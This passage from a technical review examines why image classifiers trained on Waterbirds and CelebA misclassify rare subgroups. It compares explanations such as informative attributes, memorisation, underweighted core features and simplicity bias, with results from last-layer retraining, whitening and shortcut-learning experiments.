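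These results fit both the second and third explanations. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the squared-score penalty as a remedy for gradient starvation. Limiting the margins of majority images keeps their gradients from fading and also discourages unequal margins, so an improvement in accuracy can't show which effect was responsible. Puli and colleagues point out that their linear task violates the assumptions of the gradient-starvation theory, but this doesn't settle what happens in a ResNet. Even models trained with the best margin-control losses misclassified nearly a fifth of the worst subgroup.

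### From linear models to deep networks

The linear results apply directly to the last layer of a network whose representation stays fixed. In ResNet-50, that layer combines 2,048 features, far fewer than the 162,770 training images in CelebA, so it has little room to memorise thousands of individual photographs unless the representation already separates them. When the whole network fits nearly every image, much of the memorising probably happens in the earlier layers, where the features change during training and the linear theorems do not apply. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to deep networks only for a restricted case in which a single layer of weights is trained.

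Experiments on real networks give some support to the idea that networks memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that disturbing a small set of critical neurons in networks trained by ERM, including on Waterbirds, substantially lowered accuracy on the minority but hardly affected the majority. This suggests that the network handles minority images partly through separate neurons. But those neurons need not store details of individual images. If they responded to the shape of the bird, disturbing them would also lower accuracy most on the minority, because the network could still classify the majority correctly from the background.

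Memorisation also can't explain the errors in the 2019 experiments with early stopping or a strong penalty, because those networks never fitted most of their exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also suggests that minority errors don't require memorisation, since their nonlinear network misclassifies the minority under an extreme correlation even though it has no fixed training set to memorise.

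## Explanation four: the network learns the right feature but gives it too little weight

On the fourth explanation, ERM produces a good representation of the core feature, but the last layer gives that feature too little weight compared with the attribute. This differs from the third explanation, in which a network fails on new blond men because it memorised its training examples instead of learning enough about blond hair. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on the standard datasets the network has often learned more than its errors suggest. If the fourth explanation is right, the remedy would be simple, because the last layer is a tiny part of the network.

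### Replacing the background with grey

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each of their versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary test images, and then on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, real backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
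| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation between bird type and background in the training data rose, accuracy fell by more than 50 points on images with real backgrounds but hardly changed on images with grey ones. Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background could tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background was grey.

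The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, could not have learned the link between bird and background from Waterbirds, but it still misclassified a quarter of its worst subgroup on real backgrounds. It may have picked up a similar link from ImageNet, or it may be bad at finding a bird in a cluttered scene. Some of the errors on real backgrounds could therefore have causes other than the correlation in the training set.

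The pattern also holds when the background is the target and the bird is the spurious attribute. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks this way, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at a correlation of 95% and 36.1% at 100%. With the birds removed, it was about 93% in both cases. The networks used the bird as a shortcut here, so networks don't always favour backgrounds.

### How a background can outvote a bird

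If some of the numbers in the representation respond only to the bird and the others only to the background, the last layer's weighted sum splits into two parts:

score ≈ bird score + background score

To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network three versions of each test image: the complete image, only the bird, and only the background. The scores for the two partial images added up to about the score for the complete one. The researchers call this logit additivity ("logit" is another word for the score).

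In the following invented example, a positive score means "waterbird".

| Image | Bird score | Background score | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible waterbird on land | +4 | −3 | +1 | Waterbird |
| Partly hidden waterbird on water | +2 | +3 | +5 | Waterbird |
| Partly hidden waterbird on land | +2 | −3 | −1 | Landbird |
| Partly hidden waterbird on grey | +2 | 0 | +2 | Waterbird |

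The network recognises the partly hidden bird as a waterbird in every case, but on land the background features outweigh the bird features. Dividing the weights on the background features by three would change the total from −1 to +1 and correct the error without changing how the network detects birds.

The grey-background results allow a rough estimate of how much the background affects scores in real networks, assuming that bird scores follow a bell curve and every misleading background lowers them by the same amount. An accuracy of 94% on grey means that the average bird score is about 1.55 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. In the network trained with a 100% correlation, the background must lower scores by about 1.85 standard deviations to reduce accuracy to 38.4%. The shift is about 0.9 for the network trained with a 95% correlation and 0.2 for the balanced one.

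### Retraining the last layer

If the fault lies in the last layer, replacing that layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for doing this deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without subgroup labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Take a held-out set of images with subgroup labels, usually the validation set. Keep every image from the smallest subgroup and a random sample of the same size from each of the others, so that the attribute no longer predicts the label.
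4. Compute the representation of each of these images, and train a new last layer on them with the logistic loss. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which helps because Waterbirds leaves only about 500 images for 2,048 weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the whole network using subgroup labels, reached worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

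The four-point fall in average accuracy on CelebA amounts to about 800 more errors on the test set, while errors on blond men fall by about 75. Half of the people in the balanced images are blond, so the new layer trained on them classifies many more people as blond.

The first explanation predicts almost the same result. In its simple model of noisy hair evidence, an ideal classifier for four equally common subgroups ignores gender and is right on 91.9% of each. The retrained network was right on 91.3% of people on average and 88.3% of the worst subgroup. Successful retraining shows that the representation contains the information about hair, but the old last layer may have given gender a large weight simply because gender was informative in the training set. The fourth explanation locates the fault in the last layer but is compatible with several causes.

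### What the retraining images reveal about memorisation

The choice of images for retraining matters. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on a balanced part of the training set, which the network had already seen. They repeated this with a network first trained without the minority subgroups, which for CelebA meant leaving out every blond man.

| Images used to train the representation | Images used to retrain the last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
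|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Full training set | Balanced held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Full training set | Balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training set without minorities | None | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| Training set without minorities | Balanced training images | 89.9% | 89.0% |

On CelebA, a representation trained without any blond men gave better results after retraining than one trained with them, when both last layers were retrained on the same kind of images. This is probably because a network represents images of blond men it has already fitted differently from new ones, so a last layer trained on the fitted images learns the wrong weights. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the representations for Waterbirds and saw such a difference for the minority subgroups, although accuracy on Waterbirds was about the same whether or not the representation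 was trained with those subgroups. These results support the third explanation's claim that networks memorise minority images, and suggest that some of the memorising happens before the last layer.

With the blond men left out, the training set still contains many blond and non-blond women, so gender does not perfectly predict hair colour. The network can tell these two groups of women apart only by their hair. It can therefore learn a feature for blond hair from women, and the retrained last layer can then use that feature to classify men.

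Kirichenko and colleagues also tried keeping the whole training set and drawing images from each subgroup equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 76.5% on Waterbirds and 56.1% on CelebA, compared with 90.2% and 80.7% when they used a balanced subset of the same data. The max-margin theory predicts such a gap, because on separable data, discarding common images can change the solution but repeating rare ones does not. Other differences between the two procedures, such as the penalty on the weights, may account for some of the gap.

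### What decides the quality of the representation

Retraining every network's last layer in the same way lets researchers compare the networks' representations. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to test whether special training methods improve the representation or only the last layer. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group distributionally robust optimisation 90.6%. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the special methods tested beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Retraining also did not improve the best networks trained by group distributionally robust optimisation, except on one dataset whose test images came from later years. The advantage of these methods therefore seems to come mostly from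 a better last layer.

Penalties on the size of the weights had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without a penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. In earlier experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, a larger penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1%, but retraining raised it to 88.0%. So two ERM networks can differ by 50 points in worst-group accuracy even when their representations are almost equally useful.

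The network's design and its pretraining made much more difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of the two datasets and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy. The highest worst-group accuracy after retraining was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Without retraining, the highest on CelebA was 51%, from a network that did not have the highest average accuracy. Networks with higher average accuracy had learned more about hair, but before retraining their last layers still misclassified about half or more of the blond men.

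Training on CelebA did not generally make gender easier to predict from the representation either. In many of the networks, a linear classifier predicted gender less accurately after training than before. A network's predictions can therefore depend heavily on an attribute even as training makes that attribute harder to recover from the representation.

### Why the last layer prefers some features

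All three earlier explanations could account for a last layer that gives the attribute too much weight. The attribute may be informative, its weight may have grown early in training and never shrunk enough, or using it may allow smaller weights overall. In 2026, Holstege and colleagues examined the third possibility using linear probes (linear classifiers, such as a retrained last layer, fitted to a fixed representation).

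A representation varies more in some directions than in others. Let λ_k be its variance along direction k, and let v_k be how much that direction typically contributes to the score. To produce this contribution, the classifier needs a weight of v_k/√λ_k, so the squared size of all the weights is

‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

The max-margin solution makes this sum as small as possible, and an ordinary penalty on the weights also reduces it. Suppose the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1. To contribute equally to the score, the bird needs a weight five times as large, which adds 25 times as much to the sum. The classifier will therefore rely on the background where it can, even if the bird predicts the label better.

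Whitening removes this preference. It centres the representation, removes the correlations between its numbers and rescales it so that every direction has a variance of 1. The sum above then becomes Σ_k v_k². Holstege and colleagues found that whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also clearly improved results on CelebA. Rescaling each number separately, without removing correlations, gave results on Waterbirds about 10 points worse than no rescaling.

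Whitening uses no subgroup labels and doesn't change the correlation between attribute and label. It also doesn't change the best possible classifier, because it only rescales and rotates the representation. If the probe had used the background only because the background was informative, whitening should have made little difference. The gain on Waterbirds therefore suggests that part of the error came from the training method's bias toward small weights, which is the third explanation. Whitening also makes the training margins more equal, which Puli and colleagues had proposed as a remedy.

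Whitening is less useful once the last layer has been trained on balanced images. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when added to deep feature reweighting, but made no significant difference on CelebA. Whitening also depends on the spurious attribute varying more than the core feature. It did not significantly help a probe on a text dataset where the spurious attribute was the presence of words such as "never", perhaps because those words do not stand out in the representation or because the task partly depends on them.

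### Evidence that networks can ignore a feature

In some experiments, networks seem not to learn the core feature at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. Every 0 appeared above a car and every 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

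They trained four kinds of network, including ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits, but replacing the photographs had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the scores. A network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

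This experiment measured only the networks' outputs, so it could not show whether they still represented the cars and trucks internally. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it with the object below the digit defining the label, and varied how strongly the two were correlated. They also trained a new last layer on balanced images to find out what the representation contained. In their images, which they call Dominoes, the bottom half showed another digit (7 or 9), a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The network was a small ResNet without pretraining.

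When the digit on top always matched the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero for all three pairings, as the results of Shah and colleagues would suggest. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, retraining the last layer let the network identify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained without the digits on top. The network had therefore learned the harder feature even when only one image in a hundred was an exception.

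At 100% the result depended on the pairing. Retraining gave high accuracy for digits and clothing but not for cars and trucks. Part of this success has another explanation, however, because a network trained to recognise one set of shapes can be useful for another. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the top digits and then retrained the last layer to recognise the bottom half:

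| Bottom half | Accuracy with a network trained only on the top digits | Network trained on both halves at 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (7 or 9) | 92.5% | About 99% |
| Clothing (coat or dress) | 92.1% | About the same |
| Photographs (car or truck) | 61.4% | About the same |

Only the network trained on pairs of digits had clearly learned something from the bottom half. For clothing, the high accuracy does not show that the network learned anything about coats and dresses from training on both halves. For cars and trucks, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

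Another of their experiments shows a more gradual loss. A small network classified handwritten digits into five classes, each usually with its own colour.

| Share of images with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ERM reached 94.5% accuracy. When the correlation was 95%, retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy, so nearly all of the fault was in that layer. At correlations of 99.5% and above, retraining still helped a lot, but the representation was also worse. A single network can therefore both learn a feature poorly and give it too little weight.

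In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small fully connected network on the images of digits above cars and trucks. Ordinary training again produced a network that ignored the photographs. Yunis then trained new networks in successive rounds, each time blocking the main directions in the weights of earlier networks. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of images, so these networks depended on the photographs. But a linear probe of the middle layers identified cars and trucks only slightly better, with accuracy rising from 65.1% to 69.3% (standard deviation 3.9 points). Yunis suspects that both accuracies are too high because the probe was almost as large as the network. A small difference in probe accuracy is weak evidence about what a network uses.

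### When training makes a feature harder to find

Low probe accuracy can mean that the network never learned a feature or that training removed information that was there at the start, since even the random weights of an untrained network preserve some information about an image. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used untrained networks as a baseline. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, trained networks from random weights, and used linear classifiers to measure how much information about each property the layers contained.

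When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape, and texture became harder to recover in one layer. In each pair, the network favoured the property that was easier to recover from an untrained network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also reports signs that networks trained on handwritten digits paired with CIFAR-10 photographs lose some of their initial random features.

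By contrast, when only one property predicted the label perfectly and another matched it in 10% to 90% of the images, the perfect predictor always became easier to recover. This agrees with the Dominoes results at 95% and 99%, where the core feature was also the only perfect predictor. Hermann and Lampinen did find a hard feature that was difficult to recover even though the easy one was an imperfect predictor, but there the hard feature was imperfect too, and the network had only 256 training examples. More powerful, nonlinear classifiers recovered it hardly any better, so the difficulty was probably not just due to the limits of the linear probe.

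Whether a network never learns a feature or learns it but gives it too little weight therefore depends mainly on how many training examples require that feature and how much harder it is to learn than the attribute. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that an extreme correlation suppresses the core feature in the XOR task. CelebA is far from this extreme because so many of its women are not blond. Waterbirds has only 240 images in which the background does not match the bird, and its core feature is more complicated than hair colour.

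### How much comes from ImageNet

The good representation of birds in Waterbirds comes largely from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks with both stages of training to networks that had only one of them:

| Training of the representation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, retrained last layer | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
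| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Without pretraining on ImageNet, retraining the last layer brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 53.9%, little better than guessing. The network had not learned to recognise the birds well from the small training set alone. A network pretrained on ImageNet but given no Waterbirds training images did far better. The stable 94% in the grey-background test is therefore weak evidence of what ERM learns from Waterbirds itself, since the pretrained network could already recognise many birds.

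Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer gave 94.0% without any other training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

On CelebA, a network can learn most of the useful representation from the face images themselves. Without pretraining, a network's worst-group accuracy was 39.8% under ERM and 85.0% after retraining, three points below that of the pretrained network after retraining. For blond men, the evidence that the network learns the core feature but gives it too little weight therefore does not depend on ImageNet pretraining.

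## Does an easy cue beat a more accurate one?

If a network used gender only for the information it carries about hair colour, it would rely on gender exactly as much as the link between the two justifies. If ease of learning also matters, the network should rely on easily detected features more than their link with the label justifies. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to control two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the label, measured here as the share of examples in which it indicates the right class. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In the four-point dataset, p set the predictivity of the spurious number and B set its availability.

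### Varying the two properties separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could change either property alone. Each example starts from a core number z_c and a shortcut number z_s. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ in one class and −μ in the other. The sign of the number matches the class with probability Φ(μ), so μ sets the predictivity: 1.28 gives 90% and 1.04 gives 85%. The network receives 100 input numbers,

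x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but no better as a guide to the label.

Both features are noisy, so some reliance on the shortcut is justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the optimal classifier for this kind of data. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, and the correlation they used between z_c and z_s, the optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s, regardless of the values of α.

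To measure reliance, they had each classifier label a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is the predicted label, +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the one with the larger α. When α_s was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even though the shortcut was less predictive, and in one example the bias reached 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks also relied more on a shortcut in plain form than on a core feature that had passed through several random nonlinear layers. Models with only linear units had little bias, but a single hidden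 layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias.

The attribute's informativeness can't explain these results, because the comparison already accounts for it. The bias also doesn't require the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Hermann and colleagues found the bias when training with squared error, which is lowest when the score equals the label.

### From artificial data to photographs

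In a second test, Hermann and colleagues turned the two numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, using each number to set the colour of one shape. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as it grew from one to five times its original area. When the circle was four times as large, the network over-used it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

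They then trained ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,200 Waterbirds images. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. A test on CelebA gave a similar result, but it used "Attractive" as the label and "Smiling" as the other attribute, so it doesn't measure reliance on gender.

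The optimal classifier in the Waterbirds comparison can use everything the bird reveals, but 1,200 images may be too few for an untrained network to learn to recognise birds. If the network can identify the bird only some of the time, relying heavily on the background may be its best option. Hermann and colleagues also made the birds larger, and removed, blurred, greyed or added noise to parts of the background. Networks, including a pretrained ResNet-50 in which only the last layer was trainable, then relied more on the bird. But blurring and noise can also remove information from the background. The artificial datasets, where the optimum is known exactly, are therefore better evidence that networks over-use available features.

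### Why the theory finds a bias only in the ReLU network

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The kernel measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the score for input x. In an extremely wide network it stays almost constant during training. The network then learns a fixed set of patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each at a speed set by a number called its eigenvalue.

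If the examples in each class lie very close to the class average, the kernel of a linear network has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. In the analysis, amplifying a feature then multiplies every prediction by the same constant and changes no classification. The approximate kernel of a ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions. One is linear, and the other takes the same value for x and −x. Amplifying a feature changes the balance between them, and the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

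α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c

A shortcut with 85% predictivity therefore outweighs a core feature with 90% predictivity once the shortcut is 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with 70% predictivity has to be 2.4 times as large. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size, and the two sensitivities do not differ until the ninth derivative. The theorem also assumes very little variation within each class and uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel.

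Linear classifiers can learn shortcuts. Those studied by Nagarajan and colleagues and by Puli and colleagues misclassified minority examples when the attribute was large. Hermann and colleagues, however, used 3,200 training examples with two informative directions and no unrelated noise. When the classes are equally common and the loss is squared error, the best linear model has the same decision boundary as linear discriminant analysis. A fully trained linear network should therefore show almost no bias in this setting, regardless of how available the features are.

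### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption that examples vary little. They model the data as clusters, with the majority examples in large clusters and the exceptions in small ones. In a linear network, patterns associated with the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance m from zero, the squared error gives a cluster with share π of the data a weight of size

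π · m / (σ² + π · m²)

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Take m = 1, a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%. If σ² is close to zero, both weights are close to 1. If σ² is 1, they are 0.32 and 0.02.

These weights give the linear solution with the lowest average loss. The first explanation therefore predicts the majority's larger influence when features are noisy. Hermann and colleagues subtract this kind of reliance before they report a bias, so the two results for linear networks are compatible. Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong squared-score penalty, the remedy that Puli and colleagues tested, gives a linear network the same decision boundary as the squared error. Limiting the margins therefore doesn't remove this source of reliance on the majority pattern.

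For real images, the researchers measured availability by how closely labels aligned with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" based on a network's typical predictions. For CelebA, the shortcut label was "blond woman" against everyone else, which differs from the true label only for blond men. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels had higher availability on both CelebA and Waterbirds, but the gaps were small. On Waterbirds, the gap was 0.018 with the squared error (standard deviation 0.008) and 0.015 with the logistic loss (standard deviation 0.045).

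Lim and colleagues found a case on Waterbirds where the availability measure fails. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network without pretraining. Its final predictions were closer to the background labels than to the true ones, yet the background labels had lower availability. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, and that rule matches the true labels better than the background labels. The same problem could affect the CelebA result. "Blond woman" is a rarer label than "blond", so it is closer to the rule that nobody is blond. Its higher availability may therefore partly reflect the unequal classes rather than gender.

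### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine predictivity and ease of learning in one formula. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections it needs. The total cost in bits, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

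cost = L + N · D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D is the average number of extra bits the rule needs per label, compared with a rule that knows the true probabilities. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network uses the features of the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

The following bit counts are invented:

| Rule | L | D | Cost at N = 1,000 | Cost at N = 20,000 | Cost at N = 200,000 |
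|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| Core feature | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Core feature and complex unreliable cues | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The core feature becomes cheaper than the shortcut at

N = (2,000 − 200) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 7,200

With fewer than 7,200 images, the core feature's better predictions don't save enough bits to offset its longer description. The third rule takes fewer total bits than the core feature once N exceeds 6,000/0.05 = 120,000. In this example, the network uses only the core feature between 7,200 and 120,000 images, and collecting more than 120,000 makes the network less reliable.

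A similar calculation is possible for Waterbirds if the bird determines the label perfectly. The background is right 95% of the time, so encoding the labels from the background takes 0.29 more bits per label than encoding them from the bird, or about 1,370 bits for the 4,795 training images. Listing the 240 exceptions would take about the same number. The bird therefore gives the shorter total description only if describing how to recognise it takes less than about 1,370 bits more than describing how to recognise the background. The third explanation involves the same comparison between a general rule and a shortcut with memorised exceptions, but it uses the size of the weights instead of the number of bits.

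### The coloured-digit test

To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label. They then added up how much worse the predictions were during training than at the end. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In the first scenario, the digit determined the label and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. A small fully connected network relied on colour when it had few training images and switched to the digit when it had more. When colour was less predictive, the network needed fewer images to make the switch.

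In the second scenario, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour was useless on its own because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 patterns that showed which meaning applied. A network that memorised these patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on the digit. With more data, it switched to the patterns and colour, which would not help on images from a new source with different patterns. Using more patterns delayed this switch.

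Across all the versions Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, because each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but the network changed features gradually. They tested only small networks on simple images, and they took L from the learning curves of similar networks. The test therefore shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when both are present.

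### A perfect feature next to several easy ones

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested the same trade-off on strings of bits. Each feature was a parity, as in *Complexity Matters*, computed from a hidden half of its bits. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. In one experiment, five short features were each right 60% of the time and a longer one was always right. A majority vote of the five would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent.

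With 8,000 training examples, a fully connected network and a transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the data, but they struggled to learn a perfect feature of ten bits or more when the short features had four or six bits. To fit the data without that feature, they must have memorised many examples. In a separate experiment without competing features, both networks reliably learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples in a tenth as many training steps. The short features therefore seem to have made the perfect one harder to learn, although the extra input bits may also have made the task harder.

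More data usually helped, as the compression account predicts. When there were only two features, one of them an eight-bit parity that was right 85% of the time, both kinds of network used the better feature in every case once they had 80,000 examples. But the formula doesn't account for training time. With 10,000 training steps, the transformer learned an 18-bit parity best from 8,000 examples, reaching 75.7% accuracy on new ones, and did no better than chance with 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. A larger dataset may therefore not get a network to use the core feature if training stops too early.

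### Preferences between equally accurate cues

If several features each predict the label perfectly, differences in accuracy can't explain why a network uses one rather than another. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created this situation with images of simple shapes in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In the training images, colour, size, shape and orientation each identified the class. In the test images, these cues indicated different classes, so a network's predictions showed which one it had used.

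A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. To estimate each feature's complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error. The features the ResNet used more needed fewer parameters. Colour needed about 1,200, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

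They suggest that networks prefer simple features because many more parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. In support of this, networks that started close to a colour-based solution returned to colour even after large random changes to their parameters. Networks that started close to a solution based on another feature drifted towards colour as the changes grew. This evidence is indirect because gradient descent does not choose parameters at random.

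### What this implies for gender and age

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled for age, gender and ethnicity. When all three predicted the class equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When ethnicity was removed from the matching cues, they relied most on gender. No attribute was as dominant as colour had been for the shapes, and the three together didn't fully explain the predictions, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for ethnicity to skin colour, but they didn't test skin colour separately or estimate the complexity of the facial attributes.

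*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) reports that in CelebA, gender expression was easier to learn than every other attribute tested except hats and glasses. Blond hair and "Young" were among the harder attributes. The paper suggests this difference may help explain gender bias in classifiers but doesn't establish the link.

These measurements suggest that a hair-colour classifier probably gives gender more weight than its information justifies, but this is an inference, because none of the experiments varied how visible gender is in CelebA while keeping its connection with hair colour fixed. Gender can't replace the core feature in CelebA, as a shortcut could in the artificial datasets, because gender alone predicts hair colour poorly. Its visibility could only raise the threshold for calling a man blond above what the odds require.

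How much the availability of gender adds to the errors depends on how clearly the photographs show hair colour. When the hair evidence was noisy, the ideal classifier described under the first explanation misclassified about as many blond men as a real network, so availability has little left to explain. If the hair is almost always clear, an ideal classifier would make few of these errors, and availability becomes a much stronger candidate explanation for the network's errors. Both sets of measurements suggest a weaker effect for age. A network should overuse age less than gender when the two predict the label equally well, but it could still rely on age if the core feature is even harder to learn.

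## What changes when model size, pretraining or data balance is altered

Researchers can test the four explanations by changing one part of training and checking whether errors on the rare subgroups change as an explanation predicts. Suppose a network uses gender only because gender predicts hair colour. Giving blond men the same total weight as every other subgroup should then remove most of the error on blond men in a network of any size, because gender no longer helps to predict the label. But if a large network relies on gender and memorises the exceptions, the extra weight should help only networks too small to memorise them.

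### Widening a model while upweighting the minority

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reweighted the loss so that all four subgroups counted equally, then varied the size of the model. For CelebA, they trained ResNet10, a small relative of ResNet-50, at widths from 1 to 96, where width sets how many features each layer computes. For Waterbirds, they computed up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, set the negative values to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

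| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every image | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The small models made mistakes on their training images but correctly classified about three quarters of the worst subgroup's test images. The large models had a lower average error but did much worse on that subgroup. They could have learned the same general rule as the small models and memorised the few images it misclassified, but they did not. This is consistent with the max-margin theory, in which weighting the training examples stops affecting the final solution once a model can fit them all.

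Differences in how well gender predicts the label can't explain the difference between model sizes, because upweighting makes gender equally uninformative at every size. The order in which a network learns features can't explain it by itself either, because when subgroups are weighted equally, relying on gender does little to reduce the loss early in training.

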